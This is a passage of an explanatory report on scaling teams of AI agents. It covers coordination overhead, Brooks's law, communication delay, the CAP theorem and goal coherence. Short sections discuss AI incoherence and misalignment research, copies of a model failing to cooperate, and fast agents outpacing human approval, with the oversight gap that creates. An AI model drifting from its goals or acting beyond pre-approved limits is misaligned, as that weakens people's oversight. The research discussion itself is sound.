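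Independent teams had an error spread of 17.2 but failed only 1.18 times as often as the single agent (on 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4%). Because the single agent already failed on more than half the tasks, no team could fail even twice as often. The other three structures failed about as often as the single agent. The large differences in overhead and error spread therefore had little visible effect on average results.

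A regression gave similar results. Neither overhead nor error spread had a statistically significant direct effect on scores (p = 0.611 and p = 0.658). Error spread did seem to do more harm on tasks where the single agent scored well (p = 0.022). That result remained significant after accounting for similarity among results from the same benchmark (p = 0.030), but not after correcting for testing 19 effects at once.

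Kim and colleagues' regression does not show that overhead is harmless. They gave each structure one fixed value for overhead and one for error spread, whatever the task, so the regression could compare only five values of each. It could hardly separate their effects from those of other differences between the structures.

The kind of task made a much clearer difference. Centralised teams solved 63.1% of financial analysis tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because different agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, centralised teams solved 28.2% and the single agent solved 56.8%. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the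 wall. Looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve in which turns grow faster than the number of agents. The curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents, but this prediction is unreliable because the curve is based on averages for team structures that differed in more than size. For example, independent teams of three agents averaged 11.4 turns, while decentralised teams of three averaged 26.1. In a separate test with one to nine agents, the weaker of two Gemini models did best with seven agents, while debating teams of the stronger model did best with fewer.

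Two other studies also found that performance peaks at an intermediate number of agents. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), token use grew with the square of the number of agents, as Brooks's count would suggest. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of one to seven agents that passed on summaries and mostly worked one after another, and cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. A well-chosen structure can apparently avoid quadratic growth in cost, but it doesn't necessarily make the largest team the best one.

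### How much time agents spend on one another

Zarov and colleagues measured coordination more directly in Avalon-M1-Mini's teams. They calculated what share of the time agents spent writing and using tools went on messages, shared documents, hiring and other dealings with the team. The share was 12% with one specialist, 27% with up to four and 30% with up to eight. These figures leave out time spent waiting for messages, so the total time lost to coordination was probably larger.

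They compared these figures with two simple models, in which each link takes up a share c of each connected agent's time. In the first, every agent talks to every other, so each of the n agents has n − 1 links and spends c(n − 1) of its time on them. In the second, the agents form a reporting tree with only n − 1 links in total. Each link takes up two agents' time, so the average agent spends 2c(n − 1)/n of its time on links. The table shows the best fit of each model and counts the chief agent as a member.

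| Members | Measured | Reporting tree | Everyone to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 16% | 5% |
| 8 | 30% | 28% | 34% |
| 9 | 29% | 29% | 38% |

The tree model fits well, but the other model fits worse than assuming that coordination takes the same share of time at every team size. In the tree model, coordination never takes more than about 32% of an average agent's time, however large the team, while in the other model a team of 22 would have no time left for the task.

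This result depends on what counts as coordination. Leaving out work on the shared archive lowers the average agent's share of time spent coordinating from 21% to 12.5%, and makes the tree model fit worse and the other model fit better. The agents' contacts were also not very tree-like. In teams of five to eight specialists, each specialist spent about 12% of its time on other specialists by the end of training, and no more than about 3% on the chief agent. Total coordination grew slowly because each specialist dealt with only some of its teammates, gaining about one contact for every three teammates added.

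Coordination also helps teams get things done. During training, teams that hardly coordinated did worse than average, as did those that spent more than 40% of their time on it. The best share was 5–15% for small teams and 15–20% for large ones. Harder problems may lead teams to coordinate more, so these figures don't necessarily show that changing a team's share would improve its results.

Zarov and colleagues put such losses into Amdahl's formula. Let p be the share of the work that agents can divide, w the share of their time that they spend on the task, u the useful share of that work, and d any delay that coordination adds. Compared with one agent, a team of n needs

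(1 − p) + p / (n × w × u) + d

as much time. Take nine agents with p = 0.8 and w = 0.7, roughly the measured value, and suppose that u is also 0.7 and d is 0.1. The team needs 0.48 times as long as one agent, so it is about twice as fast. Without any losses, it would be 3.5 times as fast. If d is as large as p, no number of agents can beat one.

### Code output and the uncounted chief

Time spent on coordination doesn't measure how much more a larger team produces. Zarov and colleagues found that lines of code grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. By this formula, eight specialists write about 2.3 times as much code as one.

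The loss looks larger than it is because N leaves out the chief agent. A team with one specialist has two members and a team with eight has nine, so output would grow only 4.5 times even if every member produced the same amount. A fit against the number of specialists would give an exponent of about 0.73 rather than 1, which is still well above the measured 0.41.

Some of the remaining gap may have causes other than coordination. Many of the tasks had a fixed target, such as rewriting a particular software library, and a larger team has no reason to write more code than the target requires. The exponent was 0.31 on these tasks and 0.66 on open-ended ones. Since 0.66 is not far below 0.73, output on open-ended tasks may have grown almost in proportion to the whole team. Teams communicated in similar ways on both kinds of task, so more messages can't explain the difference. But more lines of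 code don't always make a program better, and results from teams of up to eight specialists are weak evidence about teams of a hundred.

Studies of human programmers conflict on whether output per developer rises or falls as teams grow. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis in which the output of open-source projects grew faster than the number of developers, and a 2016 study of 58 projects in which output per developer fell as teams grew.

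### The mythical man-month in agent teams

In November 2026, Wu, Liang and Hu tested Brooks's idea on AI agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. As teams grew, the number of tokens per agent fell and then rose, and for most applications it was lowest at around eight agents. They interpret this as the team size at which the benefits of parallel work balance the coordination costs.

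Total token use still rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens to build an application. A simple example shows how token use per agent can nevertheless be lowest at eight agents. Suppose planning a project takes a fixed 64 units of tokens, each agent adds 10 units, and coordination adds n² units for n agents. Use per agent is then 64/n + 10 + n, which is lowest at eight agents, but the total rises from 75 units for one agent to 208 for eight.

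Tokens per agent combine coordination with other work, and this part of the study did not compare how well the applications worked or how long they took. The rise beyond eight agents is consistent with Brooks's law, but it doesn't show that a ninth agent would delay a project.

Wu and colleagues then tried the remedy Brooks recommended, a "surgical team" in which a surgeon does the central work and others assist. In their version, a coordinator divides the work among specialists, who communicate mostly through the coordinator. On five applications, this team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed 82.0%, with nearly the same number of tokens. Five applications are too few to tell whether the team was better. The team took 214 seconds on average and Claude Code took 160, but most of that difference came from one application. The team also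 beat MetaGPT, an older system of agents with fixed roles, by 84% to 51%, but used four times as many tokens and almost six times as much time.

### What hierarchy saves and loses

A coordinator reduces the number of links in a group of n members from n(n − 1)/2 to n − 1, or from 4,950 to 99 in a group of 100. This doesn't help much if the coordinator has to handle all 99 links itself. In Gunther's formula, every member spends κ hours on each of the other n − 1 members. With a single coordinator, only the coordinator spends that much time, but everyone else may have to wait for the coordinator.

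More layers solve this problem. If each manager has ten subordinates, three layers below the chief are enough for 1,111 members, and nobody has more than 11 links. But a fact known at the bottom of one branch may have to pass through six links to reach the bottom of another. If each person or agent along the way passes on 90% of what matters, only 53% arrives. Hierarchies are therefore bad at problems where different members hold the decisive facts, like the hidden profiles that agents failed to solve on HiddenBench.

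During training, Avalon-M1's teams developed a middle layer between the chief agent and the specialists. In software projects, the share of specialists hired as lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11%. Other specialists read the lead's work record 15 times as often as one another's. When there was a lead, the chief agent inspected the other specialists 89% less. The lead was mainly a builder, much like Brooks's surgeon. Only 6.5% of its actions were for coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists. It took in about five times as much text from teammates as it passed to the chief. Most of that reduction is presumably useful, but the chief is unlikely to notice if the lead leaves out something important. A mistake by the lead also affects everyone who builds on its code.

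### Modules and shared boards

Dividing the work into modules with agreed interfaces, like pandoc's file converters, removes much of the need for members to communicate. But fixed assignments are hard to change when one agent falls behind. In the experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, the slowest agent in a round took 2.6 seconds longer than average in teams with assigned work, and 1.4 seconds longer in teams whose agents chose their own work and could pick up unfinished subtasks. The delays with assigned work were longest when subtasks depended on one another. Modules also make it harder to find improvements that require changing several of them at once.

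A shared board lets an agent post a finding once instead of sending it to every teammate, but it doesn't reduce the amount of reading. If 100 agents each post one note and read all the others, they still read 9,900 notes in total. In Avalon-M1's teams, the number of pairs that exchanged private messages grew only in proportion to the number of specialists, N. But the number of times agents read one another's work records grew as N^1.87, almost as fast as the number of possible pairs, so twice as many specialists did 3.7 times as much of this reading. Agents can read less by following only certain channels, but they risk missing something they need.

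### Agents that agree too much

Boards and debates can also make agents more alike, so that each new member contributes less. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula that statisticians use for samples of similar people. If the correlation between any two agents' answers is ρ, then N agents are worth

N / (1 + ρ(N − 1))

independent ones. This is Amdahl's formula with ρ in place of σ, so the limit is 1/ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a thousand agents provide no more independent evidence than two.

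Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly small models. On arithmetic word problems, 30 agents that debated by reading one another's answers were worth only about 1.8 independent agents. When each agent instead reconsidered only its own earlier answer, 30 agents were worth about 6 independent ones. On hard multiple-choice questions, the agents agreed so strongly from the start that debating teams of any size were worth about 1.2 independent agents.

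Agents also become more alike when they converge on the right answer, so agreement is not always harmful. On the word problems, debate corrected more agents than it misled. But accuracy rose by up to 18 points when agents reconsidered their answers alone, and debate produced results within 3 points of those. Reconsidering seems to have helped the agents much more than their teammates' arguments did.

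Limiting how many teammates each agent could see did not remove the ceiling, but combining three different models in one team raised it because their answers were less alike to begin with. A developer can estimate the ceiling before paying for a large team, since trials with up to five agents predicted the results for 30 agents with an average error of at most 12%.

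## How delay and inconsistency limit a widely spread system

Even agents that exchange few messages lose time waiting for one another, because every message takes time to arrive. The faster the agents think, the more they could have done in that time. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second, the rate that Zarov and colleagues assumed, could write 10 tokens in the 0.2 seconds it might wait for a reply. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, expects to run fairly large models at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026). At 10,000 tokens a second, an agent could write 2,000 tokens, or several pages of text, during the same wait.

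Faster computers can't shorten this wait much, because it depends on the speed of light. Opposite sides of the Earth are 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface, and light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. A round trip therefore takes about 0.2 seconds. The table shows how long such delays would feel to a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human one.

| Round trip | Actual time | Time for the fast mind |
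|---|---|---|
| Across the Earth | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| To the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes |
| To Mars at its closest | 6 minutes | 4 days |
| To Mars at its farthest | 45 minutes | 31 days |

Two such minds on opposite sides of the Earth could correspond as people do by email, but the delay would be too long for a conversation. They would exchange messages much more slowly than two minds in one building, but still quickly by human standards, since a thousand consecutive exchanges would take less than four minutes.

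### How large a single mind can be

In a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom estimated how large a brain can be if a signal has to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, so a signal covers at most 60 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds available each way. A sphere of that width has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, about 80 times that of a human brain. Bostrom's limit for an electronic brain is 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the volume of a dwarf planet about 1,050 kilometres across.

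The size limit shrinks as thinking speeds up. If the electronic brain runs 1,000 times faster, the round trip has to take 10 microseconds to keep the delay the same relative to its thinking speed, so the sphere can be only about a kilometre across. At a million times the speed, it can be about a metre across.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measured the same problem with a ratio:

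S = length / (signal speed × time per step).

S is the number of steps that one part of a system completes while a signal crosses the whole. In a human brain, a signal travels about 0.1 metres at 100 metres a second, which takes about a millisecond. A neuron also takes about a millisecond per step, so S is about 1. Sandberg calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could span 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. This limit is much larger than Bostrom's, mainly because Sandberg allowed a tenth of a second for a crossing, on the grounds that the human mind as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act.

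Sandberg also sketched a computer called Zeus, a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its switches take about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) per step. S is 1 for a unit of Zeus 0.3 millimetres wide and about 40 billion for the whole ball. A second design, a swarm of machines surrounding the Sun at the Earth's distance from it, has an average delay of 660 seconds between distant parts. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as more than a week.

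Heat also pushes designers towards large, slow machines. Sandberg's later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a sphere that cools only by radiating from its surface. With one kind of circuit, the sphere could have a radius of 470 metres at full speed. Slowing the circuits to 3% of that speed cuts their heat by a factor of 1,000 and allows a radius of 470 kilometres. Total computation rises about 30-million-fold, but the largest part that can stay synchronised becomes only about 30 times as wide, so the machine has some 30,000 times as many parts out of step with one another. Which machine is better depends on whether the task needs one mind or many loosely connected ones.

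### Delay is different from bandwidth

*Bandwidth* is the amount of information a link carries per second, while delay is the time before any of it arrives. More antennas could send a library to Mars in less time, but the first page would still take at least three minutes to arrive. Sandberg quotes a saying among network engineers that money can solve bandwidth problems, but the speed of light is fixed.

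Engineers sometimes accept lower bandwidth to reduce delay. Nvidia is testing simpler routers that carry 200 gigabits a second instead of 400 but pass signals on in under 50 nanoseconds, Computer Weekly reports. Dally said that communication causes most of the delay when a model has to answer as fast as possible.

A single fast model has to fit in one building, though a team of such models can spread across the world. A model that writes 20,000 tokens a second has 50 microseconds for each. If its chips have to exchange results 100 times in sequence to produce a token, each exchange has half a microsecond, in which light travels about 100 metres through fibre. If every exchange is a round trip, the chips can be no more than about 50 metres apart, even if they compute instantly.

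Bandwidth also limits large systems. In Zeus, only 1% of the links are long, yet the wiring takes up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer 1,350 metres thick around it. AI teams are also limited by how fast each agent can read. Zarov and colleagues assumed that an agent reads 15,000 tokens a second and writes 50, so it can keep up with the full output of at most 300 others. In a larger group, agents have to rely on summaries or search, however fast the network is.

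Communication will probably become slower relative to thinking. Sandberg (2018) points out that computing power appears to be far from any fundamental limit, while communication has already reached its maximum speed.

### Two sites with one plan

Delay becomes more than a nuisance when several sites change the same thing. In 2002 the computer scientists Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved what engineers call the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer had proposed two years earlier. It concerns three properties of a system that stores data at several sites:

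- *Consistency*: every request gets the result of the latest completed change, as if there were only one copy of the data.
- *Availability*: every request to a working site eventually gets an answer.
- *Partition tolerance*: the system keeps its guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages between sites.

No system can guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of broken links all at once. In the proof, the link between two sites is broken. Someone changes a value at site A, which has to confirm the change because the system must stay available. Someone then requests the value from site B, which has to answer for the same reason. B has received no message from A, so it is in the same state as if nothing had changed, and it returns the old value, which breaks consistency. B could avoid this only by waiting, possibly forever, which would break availability.

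A late message causes the same difficulty until it arrives. The computer scientist Daniel Abadi later stressed that designers face a similar choice even when the network works normally, because a site can either wait for the others to confirm or answer at once from its own copy.

For example, suppose teams at two sites, A and B, are designing a drone that may weigh at most 10 kilograms. The shared plan adds up to 9.2 kilograms. Site A adds a 0.5-kilogram camera, and site B, which hasn't heard about the camera, adds 0.6 kilograms of battery. Either change alone would keep the drone within the limit, but together they bring it to 10.3 kilograms. Software that merges the two files would not detect a conflict, because the teams edited different lines.

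The teams could avoid this in three ways.

Suppose that two sites each ask the other before every change, that both run at 1,000 times human speed, and that a change takes 10 minutes of their own time. If they were on opposite sides of the Earth, they would spend a quarter of their time waiting for replies. They would spend about 80% of it waiting if one were on the Earth and the other on the Moon, and nearly all of it if the other were on Mars.

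Sites can also merge their changes later, each working on its own copy of the plan and comparing copies from time to time. They lose no time waiting but have to undo some work. If two sites change parts of a 10,000-part plan at random and merge once per signal round trip, the expected number of clashing pairs of changes is the square of the number of changes each site makes between merges, divided by 10,000. Between the Earth and the Moon, each site makes about four changes per round trip, and clashes are very rare. When Mars is closest to the Earth, each makes about 600, and there are about 36 clashes. When it is farthest, there are about 2,000 clashes. Clashes per merge rise with the square of the sites' working speed, so a method that suits people can fail for fast agents.

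The sites can divide the margin in advance, so that each may add up to 0.4 kilograms without asking. The drone then never exceeds its limit and nobody has to wait, but site A can't add its camera, even if site B doesn't need its share.

Teams of language models face these problems too, with added complications. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that agents, like computers in a network, can act on stale information, and that letting only one agent at a time update a shared resource improves consistency. But agents write in ordinary language rather than the fixed-meaning messages computers exchange, so a message can arrive on time and still be misunderstood. A language model may also fail by sending a plausible but wrong answer, whereas standard designs often assume that a faulty machine fails in a well-defined way.

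### Coherence of purpose

Parts of a system can also work towards different goals even when they have the same information. A faster network doesn't fix this problem, which can arise even within a single agent if its goals shift during a long task.

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran a small, informal survey for an essay called *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Some people ranked a list of AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked the same list by how coherently each behaved. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. The survey measured impressions rather than behaviour. A worm may seem coherent because it can do so little, and a famous person or a large company may seem less coherent because people know far more about their conflicting aims. The AI models of 2023 also could not work alone for long,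 so the survey is now mainly of historical interest.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea on models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts. *Bias* is the error that remains in the average result, and *variance* is the scatter around that average. They define

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

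Incoherence can be scored from 0, for a model that always makes the same mistake, to 1, for a model whose errors all come from random variation. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less.

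The measure can misrepresent progress. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a strong one has 0.05 for each. Incoherence rises from 25% to 50%, although the strong model is better in both respects. Someone who wants to know whether to trust a model with a long task needs the variance itself, not just its share of the error.

Long runs may also result from trouble rather than cause it, since a lost model keeps going. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing longer and shorter runs on the same question, but a model can get lost on one attempt and not on another. Varying answers also don't prove that a model lacks a steady aim, because an agent can pursue the same goal in different ways.

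Newer models can stay on course for much longer when something corrects them. The model behind Claude Fable 5.2 worked for 30 hours to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. Lean rejects a faulty step however long the run has lasted. These successes are therefore weak evidence of how models would perform on long tasks that lack such a check, like running a company.

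Distance could add a slower drift. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a forum essay, argues that human cultures have started to converge because ideas now travel quickly relative to the speed of thought. For electronic minds that think about a million times faster, communication would again be slow relative to thought, so their communities might grow apart as isolated peoples once did. A commenter objects that an AI whose goals require contact can simply wait, and that minds need not always run at full speed. That is a sensible answer for a system with a single operator, but competing groups would find it harder to wait, because a group that slows down to stay in touch may fall behind one that doesn't.

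### What identical copies would and wouldn't solve

Bostrom suggested that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the conflicts of purpose that weaken human organisations. Copies do have some advantages. They don't need to learn one another's habits, and Genewein and colleagues point out that copies could directly share what they learn by averaging the changes training makes to their weights.

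However, copies with the same weights don't necessarily have the same goal. Zarov and colleagues had copies of one model play a public-goods game and a stag hunt, and the copies often failed to cooperate. Each copy had its own account and interests, so the games are not a fair test of copies that share one task. But real organisations also give members separate budgets and targets, and copies given such targets may compete as people do.

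Copies also stop being identical once they have different experiences. Bostrom imagined a billion copies synchronising their databases so that each knows everything that any of them learned in the previous hour. At 1,000 times human speed, each copy would have about 42 days of experience in that hour, long enough for two copies to commit to incompatible plans for good reasons. In the drone example, the drone would still be too heavy even if both sites ran the same model with exactly the same goal.

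Averaging the outputs of identical copies reduces random variation but not the bias they share. If squared bias and variance are each 0.05, a single run has an expected squared error of 0.10. Averaging ten independent runs lowers it to 0.05 + 0.05/10 = 0.055, and averaging a thousand lowers it to almost exactly 0.05, the error that every copy shares. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several runs made results more coherent, but noted that this is often impractical for agents that act in the world, where nobody can reset the situation and try again. Copies therefore make it easier to act consistently, even when they are wrong. Finding the errors they share requires checkers with different training or evidence.

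### Waiting for tools, experiments and people

For systems on Earth, network delays usually matter less than waiting for everything else. These are typical delays and how long they would seem at 1,000 times human speed.

| Delay | Actual time | Time for the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling a program | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| A person's approval | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| A laboratory test | 1 week | 19 years |
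| A new factory | 2 years | 2,000 years |

At Nvidia's 2026 developer conference, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that programmers rarely worry about how long a compiler takes to start, but that such delays will hold back agents that work much faster than people. He also expects that business software will need to be redesigned, Computer Weekly reports. Dean has estimated that even an infinitely fast model would make an agent only two to three times as fast if its tools stayed as slow as they are. By Amdahl's formula, this estimate implies that tools take up a third to a half of the agent's time. If they take up half, making them five times as fast would raise the maximum speedup from twofold to tenfold.

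Of these delays, those caused by software tools are the easiest to shorten, because AI can help rewrite the tools. Experiments are harder to speed up. Genewein and colleagues list weather, living organisms, economies and societies among the things that may be impossible to simulate precisely enough, so researchers have to observe them in real time. Construction also takes time, energy and materials, though AI can shorten the design stage. At Nvidia, eight people used to spend about ten months adapting a library of up to 3,000 standard circuits to each new manufacturing process. A program trained by reinforcement learning now produces better designs, but a factory still has to make the chips.

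*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed that could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon and would watch a falling teacup for hours. Since physical events would not speed up with the mind, it could finish that quickly only if the thesis needed no new experiments. A mathematics thesis might need none, but a biology thesis would usually require waiting for cells to grow.

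A research project with ten rounds, each made up of four weeks of thinking and a one-week experiment, takes 50 weeks. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the four weeks shrink to about 40 minutes, but the project still takes about ten weeks because time is the scarce partner. Thinking even faster wouldn't loosen this limit, but choosing better experiments could. If the researcher then needs only four rounds, the project takes about four weeks. If none of the ten experiments depends on the results of another, a laboratory with enough equipment could run them all in one week.

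Human approval is slow because people take in and give out information slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) reviews nearly a century of measurements and puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, enough to specify roughly a hundred words of English a minute. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens a second produces about 450,000 words a minute, which a person would need about 30 hours to read.

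Like a site with a broken link, an agent that needs approval must therefore either wait or act on old instructions. Sandberg (2018) lists this gap between a system's speed and that of its oversight among the risks of faster computing. People can narrow the gap by approving limits in advance, such as a budget, and saving their attention for actions that are hard to undo. This works only if the agent, or a program that monitors it, can recognise when an action falls outside the limits.

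### Designs that tolerate delay

The human brain handles its own delays by leaving most perception and movement to fast, low-level systems, with slower systems stepping in when necessary. Sandberg suggests that much larger minds could use the same arrangement with more levels. Each building might hold a tightly synchronised group, the groups on one planet might exchange results every few seconds, and planets might agree only on broad aims, so the slow top level would have few decisions to make.

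Delay does less damage to such a design when its parts share knowledge than when they share plans or resources. For example, if two sites each add proofs to a library of theorems, they can combine their copies in any order and get the same result. An old copy is incomplete but not wrong, and at worst both sites prove the same theorem. If the sites share a budget, however, delay can lead them both to spend the same money.

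Model training can also tolerate infrequent communication. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of processors train copies of a small language model separately and merge them only every few hundred steps. This worked as well as constant synchronisation and needed 500 times less communication. However, all the groups had the same well-defined objective, and averaging their weights could reconcile any differences, whereas two teams that have designed different drones can't average their designs.

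Separation can even help by preserving variety, as it did in Derex and Boyd's experiment with virtual remedies. A system spread over several sites gets this variety without extra effort, as long as the sites eventually exchange what they find and don't all start from the same model with the same instructions.

A delay-tolerant design loses any gain that depends on frequent exchange. Suppose a discovery takes 100 steps, and each step needs the latest result from the other site. Between Earth and Mars at its farthest, the steps take at least 37 hours, because each has to wait 22 minutes for a signal. In one building, fast minds might finish in seconds. If the same 100 steps can run as two separate chains of 50, with the sites combining their results at the end, the distance adds only one 22-minute delay.

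Local autonomy also wastes resources that a well-informed group would have shared, like the unused weight allowance in the drone. And when two sites each hold part of the evidence, as in a hidden profile, both may act on the wrong conclusion before they combine their evidence. Designers can reduce these losses by keeping the parts of a task that need constant exchange at one site, and by making sites wait before irreversible decisions.
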